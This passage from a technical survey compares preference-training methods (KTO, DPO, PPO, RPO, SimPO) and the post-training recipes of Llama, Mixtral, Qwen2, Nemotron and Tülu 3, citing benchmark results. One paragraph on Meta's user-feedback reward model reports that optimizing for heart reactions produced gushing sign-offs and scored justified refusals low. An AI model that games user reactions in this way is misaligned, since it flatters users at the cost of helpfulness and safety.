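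The second theorem concerns contradictory labels, where people disagree about which response is better. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on β and the share of people who prefer each response, so it can still favor the minority's choice. If a prompt has two possible responses and 60% of people prefer a to b, the factor at β = 0.1 is about 58. If the reference model made b 100 times as probable as a, b therefore remains more probable at DPO's optimum. A KTO update always makes a more probable relative to b, provided that λ_D = λ_U and z₀ is constant during the update.

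The theorem compares DPO's final optimum with the direction of a KTO step. DPO's early steps also favor *a*, but DPO stops moving toward *a* once the odds have changed by the right factor. Under the theorem's conditions, KTO has no such stopping point. With enough training it would produce *a* every time, even with a majority of only 51%, although the push toward *a* would then be weak. KTO can therefore prevent the minority's choice from winning, but it does this by ignoring the minority altogether. In their impact statement, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO resolves contradictions in favor of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that wide use of such models could make people's preferences more alike.

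"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO if the feedback is already binary, especially if good and bad examples are unequal in number. It says DPO will probably work better for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit.

### What splitting the pairs leaves in place

KTO changed the statistical model more than IPO did. It doesn't fit a Bradley-Terry likelihood, and its loss doesn't compare two labeled responses. It also made a new form of feedback usable. But like DPO, it pools all labelers and uses the log ratio to measure reward. It normally keeps the reference model too, though a version without one scored 47.5 on GSM8K, between DPO and standard KTO.

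The main experiments still used existing preference datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues marked each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad, which they call a naive assumption. "Good" here means better than one other response. In UltraFeedback, a response that GPT-4 rated 4.25 becomes bad if its partner scored 4.5, and a response rated 3 becomes good if its partner scored 1.5. A developer who has ratings could set a threshold instead, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, but in UltraFeedback the labels would still come from GPT-4. The experiments with one response per prompt and with 90% of the good responses removed show that KTO doesn't need the pairs during training, but not how it performs on labels that people gave without comparing responses.

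### Unpaired feedback in use

Labels in mathematics are naturally binary, because an answer is right or wrong. In *Orca-Math*, Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft used KTO in the same month the KTO paper appeared. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 200,000 word problems with solutions by GPT-4-Turbo, had the model write four solutions to each problem, and used GPT-4 to check whether its final answers matched GPT-4-Turbo's. They still arranged the results in pairs, and for the roughly 80,000 problems that had no wrong solution, they used wrong solutions to other problems.

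KTO then reached 85.06% on GSM8K and DPO 84.23%, a difference of 11 questions out of 1,319. Without those 80,000 problems, KTO scored 85.22% and DPO 60.73%. Mitra and colleagues take this as evidence that KTO is more robust. Both methods ran at the same learning rate, twice Zephyr's, so different settings might have prevented DPO's drop. A second round of KTO brought the final model to about 87%.

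*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, extended KTO to the individual steps of a solution. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct marks every intermediate step as right or wrong. The loss combines the ordinary KTO term for the final answer with a second KTO term for the steps, which has its own reference point.

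Lin and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that solved 53.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After three rounds, ordinary KTO reached 60.6% and Step-KTO 63.2%. An iterated form of DPO with an added imitation term was ahead of ordinary KTO after the first round, at 58.2%, but fell to 55.4% by the third. The share of correct answers that contained a faulty step fell from 27.3% to 21.1% with KTO and 19.9% with Step-KTO, so KTO achieved most of the reduction without any labels for the steps. To compare fairly with methods that need pairs, they used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so their experiments don't test KTO's ability to handle unbalanced data.

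Other users of KTO have gone back to splitting pairs. For the medical dialogue model in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), researchers rewrote doctors' replies in a more soothing tone, then marked the rewrites as good and the originals as bad. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO at LinkedIn to a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. They stress that unpaired feedback is abundant, but one of their two training sets was a binarized version of UltraFeedback. KTO also does not always add much. In *A Post-Training Enhanced Optimization Approach for Small Language Models* (2024), it improved a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters about as much as further supervised fine-tuning did.

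Nobody seems to have published a count of released models trained with KTO, so it is hard to say how common they are. Contextual AI released 56 research models trained with eight methods, including KTO. Most of the other examples here are also research models, and none is documented as a widely used product. NVIDIA later used binary classifier optimization, a related method for binary labels, in Nemotron 3.

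*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented use of unpaired feedback from a product, which doesn't involve KTO. Users of Meta's AI assistant can attach a heart emoji to a response, though only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict this reaction, counting every message without a heart as a negative example. They used it in reinforcement learning with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which still learned from annotators' preference pairs.

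In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the model trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It also scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and optimizing for the reaction could produce closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the training data, and relied on the safety reward model to correct for them.

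## 2024: DPO at Meta and other larger developers

Hugging Face and Ai2 had used DPO to add a training stage that most open-weight developers left out. Meta, by contrast, already had a working PPO pipeline. It trained Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, with rejection sampling and PPO. A year later, it described training Llama 3 with rejection sampling and DPO. Meta documented both pipelines in detail, so readers can see what else changed between them.

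### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger version of the InstructGPT pipeline. Annotators wrote a prompt, received responses from two versions of the model and chose the better one. They also marked how strongly they preferred it, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. It stopped collecting handwritten demonstrations at 27,540 because the fine-tuned model's own answers were often about as good.

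Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, since the two goals can conflict. It added a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss, which was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

With a margin of m = 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model scored the annotators' preferred response higher in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of pairs in the weakest category.

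Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it. After that, Meta also ran PPO on the resulting model. A PPO iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. Because PPO was a late addition, Meta could drop it and keep most of the pipeline.

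### The Llama 3 loop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers models of up to 405 billion parameters. Post-training took six rounds, and each went roughly as follows:

1. Annotators talk to several Llama models and compare two responses, from different models, at each turn. They mark one of four strengths of preference. For some prompts they also improve the chosen response, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix.
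2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The loss is Llama 2's without the margin, which had brought less benefit as the data grew. An edited response ranks above the chosen one.
3. The latest chat model, usually the best one from the previous round, writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on the winning responses, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
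5. DPO trains the resulting model, mainly on the most recent comparisons.
6. Meta averages the weights of models trained on different data or with different settings, which it does at the reward-model and supervised stages too.

The reward model affected the final model through step 3, because it selected the responses that the model learned to imitate in the supervised stage. Meta also used it to clean the data, keeping an example if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the highest rating. These two methods often selected different examples.

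Using recent comparisons in step 5 keeps the DPO data close to on-policy. The responses come from the best models of the previous rounds, so they resemble what the model being trained would write. Zephyr, by contrast, learned from responses by 17 other models.

Meta trained both the reward model and DPO only on pairs in which one response was marked "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs whose responses were too similar. It may have done this because, in the Llama 2 results, reward models did little better than chance on the closest pairs and annotators agreed less about them. But the filter probably also removes many pairs on which people have good reasons to differ, so the remaining data overstates how much people agree.

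General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Meta gives these shares but not the total number of comparisons.

### Two changes to the DPO loss

Llama 3 uses special tokens to mark where a message begins and ends. These tokens appear in both responses of a preference pair, so DPO raises their probability in one response and lowers it in the other. Meta suspected that this made some models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly, so it left the tokens out of the loss.

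The other change was to add the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) − 0.2 · log π(y_w | x)

This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen response probable, which DPO's own loss does not. In the earlier example, the added term is 0.6 higher for log ratios of −1 and −6 than for +2 and −3. (This assumes that the term sums over the tokens of a response. Meta describes the term in words only and does not mention dividing by length.)

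Meta set β to 0.1, the same value as Zephyr, but used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times Zephyr's and slightly above the rate that Lambert had criticized as high in NVIDIA's 2023 experiments. Meta does not explain the choice, though the added term may have made larger steps safer. The usual advice to train DPO at very low learning rates evidently did not apply to every setup.

### Why Meta chose DPO

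Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, DPO required less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response obeys explicit constraints.

The computational reason is easy to believe, because PPO must generate text throughout training and the largest Llama 3 model is almost six times the size of the largest Llama 2. The claim about performance is harder to assess, because Meta published no scores comparing the two methods and did not say how carefully it had tuned PPO. Still, Llama 3 is the clearest documented case of a developer replacing a working PPO pipeline with DPO.

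### Mixtral 8x7B Instruct

In December 2023, a few weeks after Lambert wrote that he knew of no commercial model trained with DPO, the French company Mistral AI released one, Mixtral 8x7B. It has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe its post-training in one sentence of *Mixtral of Experts*, as supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on "a paired feedback dataset". They don't disclose who wrote the responses, who or what labeled them, the value of β or the reference model.

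Mixtral Instruct scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, above Tülu 2's 7.89. Jiang and colleagues also reproduce the Chatbot Arena ranking of December 22, 2023, which is based on people's votes. Mixtral Instruct had a rating of 1121, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 had 1110, and Llama 2-Chat had 1077. Tülu 2 and Llama 2-Chat started from the same pretrained model, and the 33-point gap between them means that people would prefer Tülu 2, the one trained with DPO, about 55% of the time. This small advantage can't be attributed to the DPO loss, since Ai2 and Meta used different data at every stage of post-training.

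### Qwen2

Alibaba used DPO in two stages on its Qwen2 models, which have up to 72 billion parameters. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an offline stage that trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, followed by an online stage in which the current model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The online stage brings back the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, but not PPO's value model or update rule.

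The labels came from several sources. Annotators ranked responses from Qwen models of different sizes. For math problems, Alibaba paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and for programming tasks it ran the code against tests. A language model also wrote small Python programs to check whether responses obeyed constraints such as a length limit. For safety and values, the language model wrote some responses that followed a set of written principles and others that broke them.

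Many of these labels are not preferences in the ordinary sense. People can disagree about which of two responses they like better, but a correct solution to a math problem is always better than a wrong one. Azar and colleagues objected that DPO has no finite optimum when a preference is certain, but for pairs like these, a developer arguably wants to drive the wrong solution's probability toward zero.

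Alibaba does not state how many pairs it used, what value it set for β, which reference model it used, or how it trained the reward model. In December 2024, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* again described an offline stage followed by an online stage that used a reward model. Alibaba reserved the offline stage for skills that a reward model evaluates poorly, such as reasoning and factuality.

### Nemotron-4 340B

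NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for preference training (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). Language models generated more than 98% of the data for both stages.

NVIDIA used the human preference data to train a reward model that predicted ratings for five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) rather than comparing pairs of responses. A weighted sum of the ratings gave the overall score. NVIDIA reports that this kind of model is better than a pairwise one at separating helpfulness from length.

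Mixtral 8x7B Instruct generated the synthetic prompts and, in the first iteration, the training data for an early version of Nemotron. That version then replaced Mixtral as the generator. NVIDIA's first data therefore partly reflected Mistral's undisclosed preference data, although it is impossible to say how much of that influence remained in the final model.

NVIDIA built its preference pairs from responses by several of its intermediate models. Where possible, it used known answers or programs to determine which response was better. For other prompts, it first used a language model to compare the responses, and counted the result only if it stayed the same after swapping their order. NVIDIA later switched to the reward model because it was right on 87% of a set of difficult comparisons, while the language models averaged 54%.

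NVIDIA first ran DPO on 160,000 of these pairs. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell as the gap between them grew, so NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the chosen response, much as Meta did. It then switched to its own variant, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which uses the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. With a for the gap between the two implicit rewards and b for the gap between the reward model's scores, the loss is:

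loss = σ(b) · log(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) · log((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)))

This is the KL divergence between the reward model's and the policy's predictions of which response wins. It is zero when a = b. If the reward model scores the chosen response only 0.5 higher, training aims for an implicit reward gap of 0.5, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. As b becomes very large, the RPO loss approaches DPO's. If b is the same for every pair, minimizing the loss is equivalent to conservative DPO, and replacing the divergence with a squared difference then gives IPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later developed RPO into a general framework that also covers some reinforcement learning methods.

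NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO, each with the previous checkpoint as the reference model. The table below gives the scores after each stage. HumanEval tests programming ability.

| | Supervised | DPO | RPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
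| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (by prompt) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO made little difference, and most of the improvement came with the first round of RPO. But RPO also used 300,000 examples, almost twice as many as DPO, with a looser filter and a longer total training time. The results therefore don't show that RPO's new loss caused the improvement.

### Tülu 3

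Ai2 published the most complete of these recipes, *Tulu 3*, in November 2024. It started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and updated the UltraFeedback procedure, using a larger and newer pool of models to generate responses and OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 to rate them. Ai2 then turned the ratings into pairs much as the Zephyr team had. For some prompts, it took one response from Tülu 3's own supervised model, which improved the results.

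The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs, about 15% of which used UltraFeedback's prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 334,302. Adding new prompts raised scores more than adding pairs for existing prompts. When Ai2 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs from the four responses to each prompt, the average score hardly changed.

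Ai2 used a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response, |y|:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − (β/|y_l|) · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

In ordinary DPO, making every token 1% more probable adds about 2 to the log ratio of a 200-token response and 6 to that of a 600-token response. Dividing each log ratio by the response's length makes both count the same, so the model gains less from favoring long responses. Ai2 set β to 5, which for a 300-token response is equivalent to a β of about 0.017 in ordinary DPO. The division also weakens the link to the original objective, because the two β log Z(x) terms now cancel only if the responses have the same length.

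In early trials on UltraFeedback, this loss averaged between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5, and the supervised starting model scored 55.7. The settings thus affected the score more than the choice among these losses did.

In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO. Ai2 had not tuned the reward model and thought PPO might improve with more work. But PPO took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Ai2 chose DPO for preference training and used PPO mainly for a final stage with verifiable rewards.

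### The recipes side by side

The table lists the five parts for each model, as far as its developer disclosed them.

| | Loss | Preference model | Form of feedback | Source of responses and labels | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2-Chat** | Imitation of rejection samples, then PPO | Bradley-Terry with a margin, in two reward models | Pairs with strength of preference | Responses mainly from Meta's models, labels from people, plus public datasets | The policy before PPO |
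| **Llama 3** | DPO with masked markers and a supervised term | Bradley-Terry, in the reward model and in DPO | Pairs with strength of preference, some with an edited third response | Responses from Meta's models, labels from people | Not disclosed |
| **Mixtral 8x7B Instruct** | DPO | Bradley-Terry, in DPO | Pairs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| **Qwen2** | DPO, offline then online | Bradley-Terry in DPO, reward model's loss not disclosed | Rankings and correctness checks, used as pairs | Responses mostly from Qwen models, labels from people, programs and a reward model | Not disclosed |
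| **Nemotron-4 340B** | DPO with a supervised term, then RPO | Bradley-Terry in DPO, a regression model's score gaps in RPO | Five-attribute ratings for the reward model, pairs for the policy | Responses mostly from NVIDIA's models, labels from programs, language models and a reward model | Not disclosed for DPO, previous checkpoint for RPO |
| **Tülu 3** | Length-normalized DPO | Bradley-Terry on length-normalized log ratios | Ratings, turned into pairs | Responses from a pool of models and its own supervised model, labels from GPT-4o | The supervised model |

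### Reward models after PPO

DPO does not need a reward model for optimization, but Meta still trained one on preference pairs and used it to select data. The other recipes only partly follow this pattern. Alibaba used a reward model to select pairs for Qwen2's online DPO, but does not say whether it trained that model on pairs. NVIDIA used its reward model for labeling and filtering, but trained it on ratings instead of pairs. Ai2 used GPT-4o to judge responses, and trained a reward model only for its PPO comparison and to initialize the value model in the final stage. Mistral disclosed nothing on this point.

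Llama 3 is the only clear case among the five in which a reward model trained on preference pairs was still used to select data, and the only one for which these reports document a switch from PPO. However, all four developers that described their data used some automatic judge, whether a reward model, a language model or a program, to select some of the training data.

### Differences in data and in loss

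All five of the later models used DPO's logistic loss or a close variant. Meta and NVIDIA added a supervised term, Ai2 normalized for response length, and NVIDIA then used a loss that accounts for the size of the reward gap between responses. The training data varied more than the losses did. Meta paid people to compare responses from its own models, while Ai2 had GPT-4o rate responses that came mostly from other developers' models. NVIDIA generated nearly all of its data synthetically and used only 10,000 human-annotated preference examples.

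The table therefore supports the claim that developers differed more in their data than in their loss, though the two have no common scale and Mixtral's data is unknown. This pattern would be expected if Lambert is right that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. Meta's own methods changed in the opposite way between Llama 2 and Llama 3, when it replaced PPO with DPO but collected preferences in much the same way.

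Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B started from the same pretrained model and both went through a form of DPO, so comparing them gives some idea of what different data can do. *Tulu 3* reports that Ai2's model, before its final reinforcement learning stage, won 33.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.2% for Meta's. It also scored 87.2 on a set of safety tests, against 75.2 for Llama. Llama did better on programming and on MMLU, where it scored 71.2 against 68.7.

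Preference training probably explains much of the AlpacaEval difference, since Tülu 3 had scored only 12.4% before DPO. Part of that gain may have come from GPT-4o, which labeled the data, rating responses similarly to the related model that judges the benchmark. The safety difference came from the supervised stage, after which Tülu 3 scored 93.1, and DPO then lowered the score.

Changing the source of the labels does not always have a visible effect. Ai2 had five language models, three from OpenAI and two from Meta, label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, though the models may still have made different errors on individual prompts.

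These recipes come from developers who released their models' weights. Companies that kept their weights closed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, published too little about their training methods in this period for us to tell whether they used DPO.

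## 2024 to 2026: experiments that change the algorithm and keep the data

Released models differ in too many ways to show how much any one part of post-training contributes. When Meta moved from PPO to DPO, for example, it also started from a new pretrained model and collected new comparisons. Starting in 2024, several groups ran experiments that changed one part of the pipeline and held most of the rest fixed.

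### Four parts of the pipeline in Tülu 2.5

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from the 13-billion-parameter supervised version of Tülu 2. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts that PPO trains on, and released the resulting models as Tülu 2.5. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The supervised model scored 56.8.

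Ivison and colleagues first trained the model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, which gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0. The lowest came from votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. They suspect that these voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the averages ranged from 56.2 to 61.0. Larger datasets were not reliably better. Training on 500,000 pairs from one web-scraped collection gave 56.9, while HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0. UltraFeedback did best, especially when the researchers averaged GPT-4's four separate ratings instead of using its overall score. They concluded that correctly picking the better response matters more than how good the responses are, and later work on delta learning developed this observation.

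They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and used the same prompts for PPO.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
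| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either algorithm.

PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness. The gain in reasoning may be because PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems. PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points in safety, but almost entirely because of Chatbot Arena, where training on the data made models less safe and PPO lessened the effect. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms were about equally safe.

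A better reward model improved PPO's results only slightly. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, a 70-billion-parameter one improved the supervised model's score by 10.3 points and a 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8. After PPO, the larger reward model gave an average only 0.6 points higher than the smaller one, mostly because of a jump on GSM8K. Changing the prompts had a large effect only when they targeted a specific benchmark. PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62% with GSM8K's own training problems as prompts and a large reward model, but adding math and coding prompts to the general mix slightly lowered the overall average.

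In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert, a co-author of the study, listed the gain from each successive step. DPO on Anthropic's data added 1.3 points to the supervised model, switching to UltraFeedback added 2.9, and switching to PPO added 1.2. He concluded that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do. He had heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but the study found no gain that large.

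Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with a larger one. In the text they describe DPO as the better method there, presumably by mistake.

### A larger advantage for PPO

Two months earlier, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had reported a bigger gap in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

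"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" argues that earlier studies had often run PPO with poor settings. PPO did better with larger batches, a reference model that slowly followed the model being trained, and a common scale for the estimates of how much better or worse than expected each token did. On the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, a supervised Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% within five attempts. PPO with basic settings lowered this to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. The changes mattered much less on the dialogue data, where PPO's score from an independent reward model rose only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611.

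The most extreme result came from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%, but the DPO model solved none because it wrote meaningless fragments of code. This result is weak evidence about learning from preferences, because PPO received test results for every program it wrote, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect solutions that came with the dataset. The score of zero also suggests that the training run broke down, which different settings might have prevented.

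### Responses that the data leaves out

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage to the preference data's limited coverage of possible responses. In their example, a reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The data contains one pair, which ranks the first response above the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss because it never gives the second. PPO cannot arrive at this policy because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

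This case requires the third response to have exactly zero probability under the reference model. The derivation of DPO rules that out, so the case doesn't contradict the proof by Swamy and colleagues that the two methods share an optimum. But it points to a difference in how the methods reach that optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives response A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%, and the only pair in the data prefers A to B. Two policies might result:

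| | A | B | C | Odds of A over B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 | 0.31 |
| Policy 2 | 8% | 1% | 91% | 8 | 1.83 |

DPO's loss is the same for both policies, because it depends only on how the odds of A over B have changed. So are IPO's loss and the hinge loss. Replacing one of these losses with another changes how hard training pushes A and B apart, but it adds no information about C. (A supervised term on the chosen response, like the one Meta added, would favor policy 1, since it rewards a high probability for A.)

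Sampling from the current model adds information about C. Policy 2 writes C nine times out of ten, so C appears in the next batch, where a reward model can score it and the KL penalty applies to it. So where the responses come from can matter even when the choice among offline losses makes little difference. The benefit depends on whether the reward model, program or person judges the new responses correctly.

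In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the flawed reward model, but the KL penalty kept PPO from raising the probability of the overrated responses.

They also tested the idea on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When they applied DPO to a Llama 2 model that had never trained on responses like those in the dataset, the resulting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. When they instead sampled new responses from that fine-tuned model and had a reward model label them, the figure reached 86.7% after one round of DPO and 99.7% after two, about the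 same as with PPO.

However, the new rounds also replaced the original labels with a reward model's, so the improvement isn't due to sampling alone. The researchers got DPO to 95.8% without new responses by removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Neither version of DPO came close to PPO in helpfulness.

### Twenty losses on one dataset

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, usually testing each on different models and data. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one code base. Li compared eight of them at several model sizes and tested 20 preference losses, including DPO, at 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the better-known losses don't use a reference model.

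Simple preference optimization (SimPO) compares the average log probability per token of the two responses and asks for a margin γ between them:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term, weighted by λ, to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where odds(y) = p/(1 − p) and p is the response's length-normalized probability:

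loss = −log π(y_w | x) − λ · log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with DPO and 19 other losses, using pairs built from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, then measured accuracy on its 1,319 test problems. Each loss had five runs with different random seeds. Comparing 19 alternatives with DPO makes it likely that at least one will seem better by chance, so Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction). No loss did significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, did significantly worse.

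This doesn't show that the other losses are equally good. ORPO scored 53.9%, four points above DPO, a difference that would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. Since the corrected test couldn't confirm a four-point advantage, it can't rule out a one-point advantage. Half of the 19 alternatives scored at least 2.4 points above or below DPO.

Li nevertheless estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point. The figure seems to come from the gap between DPO, IPO and KTO in a separate comparison at the same size. That gap was initially 1.2 points, but Li then found that a bug had given every run the same data order, which made supposedly independent runs identical. After Li fixed the bug and repeated the runs, the gap was 3.2 points. The bug may also have affected the larger test. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses finished training at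 exactly the same value on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with their varying test scores.

The settings may also have hurt some of the losses, since Li did not tune them for each loss. For SimPO, Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, whereas Ai2 had used a β of 5 for its own length-normalized loss. At Li's settings, the chosen response's tokens must be on average about 148 times as probable as the rejected one's before the gap in average log-probability, multiplied by β, equals the margin γ. Training therefore keeps trying to widen the gap on nearly every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly.

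### SimPO from last to first

The study's most surprising result came from the comparison across sizes. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. SGRPO is an online method based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
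| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods on models with up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li doubts that LoRA caused the reversal, because it made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

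Formatting is a more likely cause. These scores count only answers in the required format, which is why the 3-billion-parameter results are so low. Under a more lenient count, the untrained model gave the right answer 62.9% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 85.0% under the lenient count, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and supervised fine-tuning 80.3%, so SimPO falls from first to fourth. The reversal between supervised fine-tuning and the preference losses remains, since supervised fine-tuning was the best offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion under either count.

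Li estimates that online training adds about nine points over offline training, based on the gap between SGRPO and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. SGRPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning was less than half as large, and at half a billion parameters it was slightly behind DPO. Li suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves enough problems on its own to learn from its successes. That would fit the coverage explanation, since an online method can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. But results among these online methods also depended heavily on the choice of loss. Two other online losses scored just 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters after one epoch of training.

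The differences nearly vanished on other tasks. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the average scores of six methods were within 0.47 points of one another. Since all the models had trained on GSM8K problems, these figures mainly suggest that the training didn't carry over.

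The study is a single-author preprint and covers only Qwen 2.5. Its pairs were made from math problems, so it can't show what happens with human preferences. Li also cites a larger comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher and colleagues, 2025), which covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. By Li's account, it used models of only one size, so it could not have shown whether the ranking changes with scale.

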